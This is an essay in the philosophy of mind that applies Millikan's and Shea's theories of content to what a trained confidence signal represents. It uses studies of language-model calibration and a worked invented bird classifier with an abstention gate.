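# What a Trained Confidence Signal Represents: Millikan's and Shea's Theories of Content Applied

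## Confidence signals and the question of what they represent

A confidence signal is a number that a system produces alongside an output, and that people or other parts of the system treat as a measure of how far to trust the output. An image classifier may label a photograph "heron" with a confidence of 0.93. A language model may answer a history question and add that it is 70% sure. Animals give comparable signs. Rats, for example, wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are more confident in (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

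The word "confidence" leaves open what such a number represents. The 0.93 might concern whether "heron" is the right label, how closely the photograph resembles the ones the classifier learned from, or how steady the network's internal state was when it settled on an answer. These mostly rise and fall together, so engineers seldom have to choose between them. When they differ, a number that is mistaken on one reading can be accurate on another. Philosophers of mind have theories about what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, and two suit this case well. Ruth Millikan derives what a signal represents from what its users need, while Nicholas Shea derives it from the information that explains how a system succeeds at its tasks.

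### Training and use

To train a confidence signal, engineers must specify an output, a target and a loss. The output is the confidence number. The target is the quantity that training pushes this number to match, such as whether the answer was correct. The loss is a formula that turns the gap between the two into a penalty. Training then adjusts the network, example by example, to reduce that penalty.

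Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten language models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The output, a number from 0 to 1, came from a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal activations. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The loss grew with the squared difference between output and target. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.2, a confidence of 0.9 would produce a squared difference of (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, while a confidence of 0.3 would produce 0.01. Before training, the confidence that the models stated when asked had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics absent from the training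 questions.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) instead trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to the same question would disagree with one another, regardless of which answer was right. They compared these probes with the confidence a model states when asked and with the agreement among its sampled answers. In the five models they examined, stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two measures (a rank correlation of 0.09), although studies often treat all three as measures of one underlying state.

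The mechanism that makes a signal is its producer, and a mechanism whose behaviour the signal guides is a consumer. The simplest consumer of a confidence signal is a gate, which either lets an answer through or withholds it (abstention), depending on the signal. How high to set the gate depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. Ghosh and colleagues offered their models one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, so the stated confidence can hardly have governed the decision.

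Other consumers pass doubtful cases to a person, or use the signal to decide how much weight to give an input. A robot that estimates its position from both a camera and a count of wheel turns can give more weight to whichever source currently has the higher confidence, without discarding either.

Confidence signals are commonly evaluated by AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. A signal is calibrated when its values match the observed frequencies, so 75% of answers given with 75% confidence are correct. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Stated confidence came close to this in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues. After rescaling, its calibration error was about half that of agreement among sampled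 answers, but it was also about half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither measure can establish what a signal represents, because whoever computes it must first decide whether the "positive" cases are correct answers, familiar inputs or something else.

### Content and error

Gauges are the standard teaching example in the philosophy of representation. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, Fred Dretske (1984) distinguished what a fuel gauge represents, the amount of gasoline in the tank, from how it represents it, for instance as almost empty. Together, these give the reading's content, which is what the reading represents as being the case. The content determines when the reading is correct, so a reading of "almost empty" is correct if the tank is almost empty. If the float sticks and the needle points to "half" when the tank is empty, the gauge misrepresents,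 because it still represents the tank as half full but that content is false.

Whether there has been an error therefore depends on the content as well as on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with the belief that today is sunny. The same weather that makes this belief true might make the belief that today is hot false. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but both have only what philosophers call natural meaning. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguishes them from representations in the full sense, which can misrepresent. Smoke from a stage machine may lead the audience to believe falsely that there is a fire, but the smoke itself doesn't misrepresent anything.

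Correlation alone can't determine what a signal represents. Suppose the position of a fuel gauge's needle represents whatever it regularly goes with. When the needle points to "half", the tank is usually half full, but on freezing mornings the float is stuck instead. The position always goes with the combined condition "half full, or float stuck", so the reading counts as correct even on a freezing morning. Any other fault could be added to the condition in the same way, and no reading would ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Choosing the strongest correlation makes matters worse. The needle follows the electric current in its own wire more closely than it follows the fuel level, so by that rule the gauge would represent the current and could never be wrong about the fuel.

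One fix is to count only the correlations that hold in good conditions. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, tree rings match a tree's age if no severe drought or fire has disturbed its growth. But something has to determine which conditions are good, and if scientists choose them, the result is only what the rings represent for scientists. Dretske instead defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate the state of something else, and a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The gauge gets its function from the people who built it.

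A state's function may still not narrow its content down to one thing. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, described a rat that has learned to press a bar for food when a light comes on. Some state in the rat's brain correlates with the light, but also with the closing of a switch, the presence of the experimenter in the laboratory, and the fact that pressing the bar will now bring food. Stich could rule out a few far-fetched candidates, such as the working order of the city's power grid, but saw no principled way to choose among the rest. When a state's content is unclear, it is also unclear whether the state is an error.

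### Two questions

We can ask both what a confidence signal is about and what makes it about that. The signal could be about the correctness of an answer, the familiarity of an input, or the reliability of an internal state. If that state is itself a representation, the signal would be a metarepresentation, a representation about another representation. What makes the signal about one of these things could be the target it was trained on, how its consumers use it, or what it correlates with. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the two questions using the linguistic terms "semantics" and "metasemantics". That "+" means addition is a semantic claim, and that it does so because of how a community uses it might be a metasemantic one. Chalmers finds that most theories of mental content rely on information, on use, or increasingly on both.

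Confidence researchers often answer both questions at once. In neuroscience, according to *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, a brain process counts as representing confidence if its activity correlates with the probability that a decision is correct. This rule assumes that confidence is about correctness. It also assumes, without argument, that the correlation is enough for the activity to represent that probability. The rule doesn't settle what the activity represents when it also correlates with something else.

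Confidence very often correlates with things other than correctness. *Phrasal Learning Is a Horse Apiece*, a study of adult language learners, recorded how sure people were of their answers on a scale of 1 to 100. They were about 24 points surer when they were right, but they were also somewhat surer when they had seen only familiar words, whether or not they were right, though this effect was smaller. Confidence also correlates with difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that disagreement in meaning among a language model's sampled answers rose with the difficulty of the problem (a correlation of 0.44), even among problems answered correctly, where differences in correctness cannot explain the relationship.

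Confusing these questions leads to practical mistakes. Engineers often treat a classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign as a warning that the input is unlike its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that this can fail in both directions. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence and a blurry photograph of an ordinary dog with low confidence. Li and colleagues treat these as failures of novelty detection, which they are for anyone who wants to detect novelty. It is less clear that the signal itself was wrong. If it was only about the choice between "cat" and "dog", the mistake was to use it as a novelty detector.

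### An invented classifier

A hypothetical classifier that names birds in photographs helps separate the candidates for what a confidence signal represents. Its designers trained the part that names the birds on a large collection of photographs and then kept it fixed. They added a second output with two values, "high" and "low", and trained it on 1,000 further photographs with a loss that penalised only "high" on a wrong answer and "low" on a right one. Afterwards they recorded two properties that the loss had not used. A photograph was familiar if it closely resembled pictures in the original collection, and novel if it did not. The network's internal state was stable if adding a little noise to the image left that state almost unchanged.

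| Property | "High" (800 cases) | "Low" (200 cases) | Cases in agreement | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 720 correct, 80 wrong | 40 correct, 160 wrong | 880 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Input | 780 familiar, 20 novel | 20 familiar, 180 novel | 960 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Internal state | 790 stable, 10 unstable | 10 stable, 190 unstable | 980 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The correlation is the phi coefficient, the standard measure for two binary variables. For correctness it is (720 × 160 − 80 × 40) / √(800 × 200 × 760 × 240), or about 0.66. The AUROC counts a tie as half a success. By every measure in the table, the signal follows the internal state best, familiarity second and correctness least well, even though it was trained only on correctness.

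The second output receives the network's activations but never the bird's true name, so training can push it toward correctness only through something the activations carry, such as stability. Yax and colleagues found a real example of this. On medical questions, one of their models produced confidence values that correlated at 0.81 with accuracy, the training target, and at 0.94 with output consistency, meaning how far the model's probabilities were concentrated on a single option. As a result, confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so a signal trained on correctness does not always track a stand-in more closely than correctness itself.

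Researchers use tables of this kind for real systems. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) draws on a test in which 20 language models chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Its screen rejects a signal that keeps at least 95% of wrong answers or withdraws at least half of the correct ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, failed by withdrawing 95% of its correct answers. The bird classifier would pass, with "high" on a third of its errors and "low" on 5% of its correct answers. But the screen is based on the assumption that correctness is the right standard, and the classifier would do even better if the same percentages were calculated for familiarity.

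One photograph shows a heron standing in reeds, much like hundreds in the original collection. The classifier labels it a crane, the signal is "high", and the internal state is stable. The signal misrepresents if its content is that the answer is correct, but it is accurate if its content is that the input is familiar or that the internal state is stable. The table includes at least 50 such cases, since of the 80 wrong answers marked "high", at most 20 had novel inputs and at most 10 had unstable states. Over all 1,000 photographs, the signal is wrong 120 times if it is about correctness, 40 times if it is about familiarity and 20 times if it is about the internal state.

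Choosing the content that gives the fewest errors would repeat the mistake about the gauge and its wire, because we would have to choose the activation that tips the output to "high", which gives no errors at all. Choosing the training target is better, since it explains why the designers would call the heron a failure. But suppose a nature reserve later installs the classifier behind a gate that sends unfamiliar birds to an ornithologist. The heron is a familiar bird, so "high" was the right value for that gate. What needs fixing depends on which reading is correct. If the signal is about correctness, it needs further training on herons and cranes. If it is about familiarity, the signal is working properly, and anyone who takes "high" to mean that the bird has the right name is misreading it.

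## Millikan's theory: content from what the signal's users need

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a signal represents in cases like the heron's depends on the history of its consumers, meaning whatever uses the signal. She published the theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, condensed it in "Biosemantics" in 1989, and in 1995 applied it to signals that both describe a situation and direct behaviour. In outline, a signal represents the condition that had to hold for its consumers to succeed on the past occasions that explain why those consumers exist. The theory begins with an account of what counts as success.

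### Functions from history

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Only the pumping kept earlier animals alive, so only the pumping helps explain why hearts exist today. Millikan calls such an effect a proper function, where "proper" has the old sense of "own". *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways an item can have a proper function F. It has F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did. It also has F if a device whose own function is F made it as the device's normal means of doing F. A chameleon's skin, for example, has the function of hiding the animal by changing colour. If a chameleon sits on a carpet and its skin produces a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, that pattern also has the function of hiding it. Confidence signals depend on derived functions like this one, because most of them concern an input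 the system has never received before.

Since functions come from history, an item can have a function that it is unable to perform. A can opener so badly made that it opens nothing is still for opening cans. A mechanism can also have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A less welcome consequence is that if a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person came together by chance, its heart would have no function, because it would have no history. Millikan accepts this, and compares mistaking the double's heart for one with a purpose to mistaking fool's gold for gold.

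In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan (2014) holds that histories other than evolution can also give things proper functions. She includes behaviour learned by trial and error, words, and artifacts that people copy because earlier ones worked. She adds that anything made for a purpose has that purpose as one of its proper functions. Engineers who build a classifier can therefore give its parts functions, but it is harder to say whether automatic training alone could do so.

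### The bee dance and the mapping rule

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees follow the dance and fly to the nectar. The dancer is the producer of the signal and the followers are its consumers. Evolution has fitted the two to each other, since the signal is useful only if the dances are often right and the followers respond to them in the right way.

The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun. If the sun is in direction *s* and the dance is at angle *θ*, the followers fly in direction *s* + *θ*. These flights fed the hive when there was nectar in that direction, and those successes explain why bees still dance and follow dances. Millikan therefore calls the presence of nectar in direction *s* + *θ* a Normal condition, capitalized because she uses the term in a technical sense. A Normal condition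 explains how a mechanism performed its function on the occasions that led to its selection, however rare they were. Because of this condition, the dance represents that there is nectar in that direction. If another colony has already emptied the flowers, the dance misrepresents, even though the dancer did nothing wrong.

The rule covers every possible dance. Turning the dance by ten degrees moves the corresponding place by ten degrees, so a dance at an angle no bee has ever used still has a definite content. Millikan compares this to representation in mathematics, where one structure represents another if its members can be paired with the other's in a way that preserves the relations among them. The dancer doesn't have to understand any of this. Millikan notes that dancers fly back to the nectar by the winding route they took to find it, while their fellow workers go straight there.

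The followers also need air to fly in and gravity to keep them near the ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan counts only conditions that vary with the signal, in accordance with the mapping rule, as part of its content. Air and gravity are the same whatever the angle of the dance, so they are not part of its content.

No one disputes that the bee's dance is about nectar. Magnetic bacteria are more like the bird classifier. These bacteria live in the sea and contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. This leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, away from the oxygen that is poisonous to them. The magnets respond to the field and not to oxygen. Dretske, who thought that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, saw that the magnets' function could be described in terms of either the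 field or the oxygen. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on what benefited the bacteria, which was getting away from oxygen and not following the field in itself. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* therefore give the content as roughly "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria and draws them up to their deaths, the magnetosomes misrepresent, even though they are aligned with the local field.

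In all these cases, content depends on the consumer. David Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys in *Teleosemantics* (2016), arguing that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines its truth conditions. Nicholas Shea proposes that a simple representation must also carry information about what it represents, and Millikan has replied to this proposal.

### A gate for the bird classifier

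The invented classifier's second output had no consumer when its designers trained it. Suppose they now add a gate and score the system as Ghosh and colleagues scored their models, with 1 point for a correct name, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a name withheld. As before, releasing a name scores better on average than withholding it only if the name is more than 2/3 likely to be correct. Of the 800 names marked "high", 720 were correct, so releasing one adds an average of 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points. Of the 200 marked "low", 40 were correct, so releasing one adds an average of 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.4 points.

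With a signal that has only two values, there are four possible gates, and the designers try them all on the 1,000 photographs.

| Gate releases | Correct names released | Wrong names released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 760 | 240 | 280 |
| Only "high" | 720 | 80 | 560 |
| Only "low" | 40 | 160 | −280 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the gate that releases only "high" doubles the score, they keep it and copy it into later versions of the classifier. The gate now has the kind of history that Millikan's theory requires. Its copies exist because earlier ones raised the score, so raising the score is its proper function.

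On Millikan's theory, the content of "high" is what had to be true for the gate to earn its points. The gate earned a point only when it released a correct name, and it lost two when it released a wrong one, whether or not the bird was familiar or the network's internal state was stable. At least 60 of the 80 wrong names it released were for familiar birds, and these lost at least 120 points. At least 70 of the 80 came from stable states, and these lost at least 140 points. On this theory, then, "high" means that the name is correct, even though "high" correlated better with familiarity and with stability.

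Familiarity may be part of the reason names marked "high" are usually correct, but that is a fact about how the producer does its job, so familiarity still doesn't belong in the explanation. Millikan (2009), in *What Has Natural Information to Do with Intentional Representation?*, argues that how a producer gets its signals to match the world is irrelevant to what makes them representations. A bee may rely on a row of trees to remember where it found nectar, but its dance isn't about the trees.

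A related worry is that content will become absurdly specific. A frog that snaps at a fly benefits only if the fly carries no disease and no crow is nearby, and critics have asked whether Millikan must include all these conditions in what the frog represents. Similarly, the classifier earns a point for a correct name only if the answer key has no misprint. The requirement about variation helps exclude this condition from the mapping rule, because a misprint is no more likely when the signal is "low" than when it is "high".

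### Correct or probably correct

It is less obvious whether "high" means that this name is correct or only that it is probably correct. When the classifier called the heron a crane, the signal was false if "high" means "correct", but it may have been true if "high" means "probably correct", because a name that is probably correct can still turn out to be wrong.

Millikan's own formulations favour "correct". She looks for one explanation that fits every past success, and each of the gate's successes was the release of a correct name. A name that was likely but wrong never earned a point. In her theory, a poor success rate doesn't weaken a signal's content either. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The slap means that there is danger, not that there is some chance of it, even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving only saved beavers when there was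 danger. On this reading, "high" was false 80 times, and "low", which means that the name is wrong, was false 40 times.

The first argument for "probably correct" is that the designers kept the gate for its total score rather than for any single release, and the total depends on how often names marked "high" were correct. Had only 60% of them been correct, each release would have lost 0.2 points on average, and the designers would have removed the gate. Even then, every point the gate earned would have come from a correct name, so correctness in individual cases can't fully explain why the designers kept it. The gate also does what a sensible designer would want when it releases a name with a 90% chance of being right, even if that name turns out to be wrong.

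This argument is hard to limit to gates. Beavers that dived at every ripple would starve, so the rate of false alarms also affected whether tail slapping survived. By the same reasoning, a slap would mean only that there is probably danger, and nearly every other signal in nature would mean only that something is probably the case. Millikan can reply that a signal's success rate helps explain whether it survives, while its content depends on what happened when it worked.

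Whether a name is "probably correct" also depends on which group of cases we count. If the group is all the photographs marked "high", 90% of the names are correct, so "probably correct" is true of every one of them and the signal is never wrong. If the group is pictures of herons standing in reeds, the classifier might be right only 30% of the time, which would make the same "high" false. The gate's history doesn't determine which group to use. Millikan finds the same difficulty in attempts to define natural information by frequencies. If pigeons in the next neighbourhood have learned to ring doorbells, for instance, it is unclear whether a doorbell here still carries the information that a person is at the door.

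For a signal with two values and one fixed gate, then, "correct" is the better reading. This changes if the second output is a number between 0 and 1 and the penalty for a wrong name varies between tasks. If the penalty is *k* points, releasing a name breaks even when its probability of being correct is *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 2/3 when *k* is 2 and 4/5 when *k* is 4. A gate that compares the signal with this threshold will release a name marked 0.7 in the first task and withhold it in the second, but release one marked 0.85 in both. This is useful only if 0.7 and 0.85 correspond to different conditions. Correctness supplies only two conditions, which isn't enough for every value to have its own, but probabilities supply enough. The natural rule is that a value of 0.85 means that 85% of names with that value are correct. Such a signal can still misrepresent, since the true figure might be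 60%, but one wrong name is no longer enough to show that it did.

### Signals that also direct

A grocery list can be a record of what someone has bought or an instruction about what to buy. If it doesn't match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the list if it is a record, and in the shopping if it is an instruction. Millikan, who takes the example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, calls the record descriptive and the instruction directive. She argues that the simplest representations are both at once, and names them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* books.

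Her main example is the call a hen makes when it finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so its directive content is roughly "come here now and eat". The chicks benefit only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to the chicks' behaviour, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

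The gate is like the chicks. It has no separate record of the penalty and calculates nothing; "high" causes it to release the name. On Millikan's account, "high" therefore means "let this through" as well as "this name is correct". Either content can fail without the other. In the heron case, the gate released the name as instructed, but the description was false. If the gate jams on a correct name, the description is true but the instruction isn't carried out, so the engineers should repair the gate, not the signal.

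Some of the appeal of "probably correct" may come from this directive side. Releasing a name that has a 90% chance of being right is a good policy even when the name is wrong. That is a reason to follow the instruction, but it doesn't make the description true. The gate with a changing penalty, however, combines the signal with a second piece of information before acting, so the signal it uses is closer to a pure description.

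### When the producer can't detect what the consumer needs

The classifier's second output never receives the bird's true name, so it can track correctness only through something else. Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is wrong with assigning content in such a case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state, B, that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads.

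The absence of snorf helped the kimu, so on Millikan's theory B means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds this not credible. A kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one if it did. If someone planted a red flag among a pack of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. It seems much more natural to say that B represents red, and that the kimu like red, which happened to save their lives.

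Millikan accepts the consequence and defends it with the example of certain desert tortoises, which walk toward anything green on the horizon because green things there are often edible plants. Being nourishing doesn't cause a plant to look green. The two properties are only correlated, so if a state must represent what causes it, the tortoise can't represent food at all. She doubts that people are any better placed, since no causal law connects human food, as such, with anything that reaches our senses, and we rely on correlations too. She requires only that the correlations persist for a reason and not by luck. She also denies that the tortoise has to think the word "food", just as seeing an apple doesn't involve the sentence "there's an apple over there".

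The tortoise is a good answer to the claim that a state can represent only what causes it, but a weaker answer to the red flag. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, argues that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than enjoying the sunrise. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't explain why a kimu would walk eagerly into a crowd of snorf. To predict what a kimu will do, one has to know that it is drawn to red.

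The photograph of the heron in the reeds plays the same role for the classifier as the red flag does in Pietroski's example. Of the three properties, the stability of the internal state best predicts which photographs will receive "high", with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.66 for correctness. But only correctness explains why the designers kept a gate that acts on "high", and Millikan's theory takes content from that explanation. Under Karen Neander's rival theory, which starts from the causes that the producer has the function of responding to, B would represent red. Pietroski's example shows that the explanation of when a signal occurs can differ completely from the explanation of why its use persists, but it doesn't show which should determine content. If the gate's owner loses out when answers are wrong, there is at least a practical reason to side with Millikan, because a theory that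 didn't count the heron signal as a mistake would hide that loss.

### Too many representations

Other critics complain that Millikan's conditions are too easy to meet. When the blood becomes too concentrated, a part of the brain called the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, which causes the kidneys to return more water to the blood. The hypothalamus is a producer and the kidneys are consumers. They evolved together, and the kidneys' response helps only when the blood is too concentrated. On Millikan's theory, vasopressin therefore represents that the blood is too concentrated. Critics find this odd, and they also object that calling the hormone a representation seems to add nothing, since we can already explain what it does by describing its causes, its effects and its function. Millikan accepts such cases, and counts adrenalin in the bloodstream as a signal that circumstances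 call for sudden exertion.

Patrick Butlin proposes to separate the convincing cases from the others by asking whether the consumer is active or merely acted upon by the signal. For a consumer to be active, the smallest mechanism that reacts to the signal must be separate from the smallest mechanism that generates the behaviour, with neither a component of the other. Ants that run toward the source of an alarm chemical meet this condition, because detecting the chemical is a separate job from running, and ants use their machinery for running on many other occasions. In the kidney, the parts that react to vasopressin probably belong to the machinery that returns the water, so the kidney would fail the condition. Butlin rejects two other tests of an active consumer, that it can respond to the same signal in several ways and that it can produce the same behaviour without the signal. A slightly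 more complicated kidney could pass either one.

Whether the classifier's gate passes depends on how the engineers built it. In the simplest version, "high" closes a switch, which releases the name. The part that reacts to the signal is then a component of the part that releases the name, so the gate fails. In another version, one component reads the signal and then calls a general display program, which also shows help messages and names that an ornithologist has typed in, so the gate passes. Both versions earn 560 points, and Millikan's theory treats them alike.

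Butlin offers his condition as sufficient for representation, given a producer and a consumer, but leaves open whether it is necessary, so the simple switch is a doubtful case rather than a clear failure. The objection also concerns only whether a signal has any content. Someone persuaded by it may deny that "high" represents anything when it only operates a switch, but has no new reason to think that "high" represents familiarity.

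### Two consumers

In Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on its consumer, so a signal with two consumers may have two contents. Suppose the nature reserve connects the classifier's second output to a router that sends photographs of unfamiliar birds to an ornithologist, while the original gate still releases or withholds names. The router does its job when birds marked "high" are familiar, whether or not their names are right. "High" therefore means that the name is correct for the gate and that the bird is familiar for the router. In the heron's case, the signal is false for the gate and true for the router. Over the 1,000 photographs, the signal was wrong 120 times about correctness and 40 times about familiarity, so it was true for one consumer and false for the other on at least 80 photographs.

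Millikan allows one representation to carry two contents, as the hen's call does. The call's contents work together because the chicks come to where the food is, but the gate and the router can require incompatible things of the signal. If the engineers retrain the second output to give "low" for familiar herons that the classifier tends to misname, the gate's score will rise, and the router will start sending birds that nobody needed help with to the ornithologist. Whether the signal is accurate then depends on which consumer is meant.

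Whether the router counts as a consumer of the signal also depends on its history. Millikan requires a producer and a consumer that have been fitted to each other, and nobody shaped the second output for the router. When first deployed, the router exploits a correlation, much as a sailor uses clouds to predict the wind. The engineers' purpose gives the router a function from the start, but that may not be enough to give the signal a second content before anyone has tested the output and the router together and kept them because they worked.

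Two consumers can also differ only in their penalty for a mistake. If a second gate loses 4 points for a wrong name instead of 2, releasing names marked "high" still scores 720 − 4 × 80 = 400 points, so its designers have reason to keep releasing them. If "high" means "correct", it means the same for both gates. If it means "likely enough to be worth releasing", it means "more than 2/3 likely" for one gate and "more than 4/5 likely" for the other. Changing the penalty would then change what the signal represents without any change to the classifier.

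## Shea's theory: content from the information that explains success

On Millikan's theory, "high" is true exactly when the name is correct. So the natural explanation of why the gate released a correct name, that it acted on a true signal, seems to mean only that it released a correct name because the name was correct. In 2007 Nicholas Shea raised a general version of this objection in *Consumers Need Information*, developing a remark by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Shea argued that if a signal gets its content from successful use, its truth can't explain why its use succeeds. He proposed that the signal must also carry information, and later built a full theory around the information that explains success.

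### The missing input

Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* sets out the argument using an old joke about a doctor who says that a pill puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A dormitive virtue is just a power to put people to sleep, so the doctor has explained nothing. Shea allowed that "the signal was true" explains slightly more, since it rules out success by luck. But it only places today's success in a pattern with earlier ones, without explaining why the pattern exists.

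Shea therefore kept Millikan's requirements and added information to them. On his 2007 version, a signal R has the content C if it meets four conditions:

- R passes between a producer and a consumer that cooperate.
- R carries the information that C.
- An evolutionary explanation of why the system exists mentions that R carried this information.
- C is the condition that made the consumer's response to R succeed in evolution.

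R carries the information that C if C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't, within some region and for a common natural reason. If the designers' testing stands in for evolution, the bird classifier's signal carries information about correctness, because 90% of the names marked "high" were correct and only 20% of those marked "low" were. The signal also carries information about familiarity (97.5% against 10%) and stability (98.75% against 5%), so the success condition must still determine which of the three it represents.

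Millikan replied in the same year that the truth of a signal can explain the success of the behaviour it causes without referring to natural information. She agreed that simple representational systems rely on information, but argued that they need what she calls locally recurrent natural information, which is different from Shea's kind.

Artiga also defends the older theory. On this theory, content depends on past successes, so the present success that we want to explain doesn't help determine the signal's content. He compares this to the difference between an adaptation and a trait that is adaptive now. An elephant's tusks are an adaptation because they helped its ancestors, even though they now attract poachers. New signals also illustrate this, since a true bee dance at an angle that no bee has used before can't merely repeat an old pattern.

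He then argues that Shea's extra condition wouldn't help anyway. Male fireflies of one species respond to the flashes of females, and a predatory species imitates those flashes to lure them. A flash therefore raises the probability of both a mate and a predator, so it carries information about both. True and false signals of the same type also carry the same information, so it is hard to see how information could explain why one led to success. And if a bee performs a new dance only once, and there is no nectar at the place it indicates, the dance has never occurred with nectar there and should have no content.

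Artiga is right that the older theory isn't circular, because "high" got its meaning from the test photographs, which don't include tomorrow's. He is also right that a correlation can't explain a single success, since the "high" on the misnamed heron carried as much information as any other. But the correlation does explain the rate of success. The gate does better than releasing everything because names marked "high" are correct more often than names in general. Information therefore helps explain success even if truth can explain individual cases without it.

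### Task functions

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) holds that content depends on how all the parts of a system work together to produce a certain kind of outcome, which Shea calls a task function. Consumers no longer have a special role. The definition of a task function covers both how reliably the system produces the outcome and why it does so.

An output F is a *robust outcome function* of a system S if and only if S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of different relevant external conditions. Outputs include movements and their effects. The inputs must differ in ways the system can detect, and small variations on one input don't count as different inputs, so a sensor triggered by 20°C doesn't gain a second input by also responding to 20.5°C. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many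 starting points, but it isn't responding to any input, so reaching the bottom isn't a robust outcome function.

F is a *stabilised function* of S if and only if a history of producing F has systematically stabilised it in at least one of these ways:

- F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
- F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it.
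- S is an organism, and F contributed directly to its persistence.

The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, tumbles in a new direction when it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, and escaping the chemical has helped keep that same bacterium alive. Learning can also produce a new stabilised function without any benefit to survival, as when a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain.

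Finally, F is a *task function* of S if and only if F is a robust outcome function of S and is either a stabilised function of S or something that a person intentionally designed S to produce. Shea includes design separately because people can build things that no feedback would stabilise, such as a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. He doesn't use design to explain where content comes from, since a designer's intentions already have content. He also distinguishes design from stipulation. A programmer can intend a database entry to represent something, and the entry then represents it whatever the database achieves. The bird classifier's designers could write in the manual that "high" means "familiar", but we could not learn from this what "high" represents in the working of the system.

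Shea's account is clearer than Millikan's about automatic training. He considers ALCOVE, a small neural network from psychology, and supposes that it has learned to sort objects into boxes A and B. Training replaced the connection strengths that led to wrong boxes and kept those that led to right ones. Feedback alone therefore makes putting an object of category A into box A a task function of the network.

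The classifier and its gate together have the task function of releasing correct names and withholding wrong ones. They do this for many species and in many settings. The designers built the gate for this purpose and kept it because of its score.

### Unmediated explanatory information

Shea explains the other half of the theory with a toy robot that moves along a workbench to a power source, where it recharges. One internal register, *r*, varies with the robot's position, and another, *t*, is set to the position of the power source. The robot subtracts *r* from *t* to get the remaining distance, *δ*, and uses *δ* to set *a*, which controls its velocity. The subtraction makes sense as a way of getting to the power source because of what these quantities correlate with.

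Shea first defines the kind of correlation that such a system can use. Item *a*'s being in state F carries *exploitable correlational information* about item *b*'s being in state G if and only if there are regions D and D′ such that, when *a* is in D and *b* is in D′, either P(G*b* | F*a*) > P(G*b*) for a univocal reason, or P(G*b* | F*a*) < P(G*b*) for a univocal reason. A univocal reason is a single explanation that holds throughout the region. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and someone who has noticed this also avoids leaves of that shade. If the leaves happen to be poisonous, the person was lucky, because the bacteria that make the meat dangerous have nothing to do with the leaves.

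A whole range of states can carry information in this sense. Someone who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings matches the tree's age can work out the age of a tree with 42 rings, even if they have never seen one with that number. This answers Artiga's objection about new bee dances, since a new dance belongs to a range of dances that correlates with the position of nectar.

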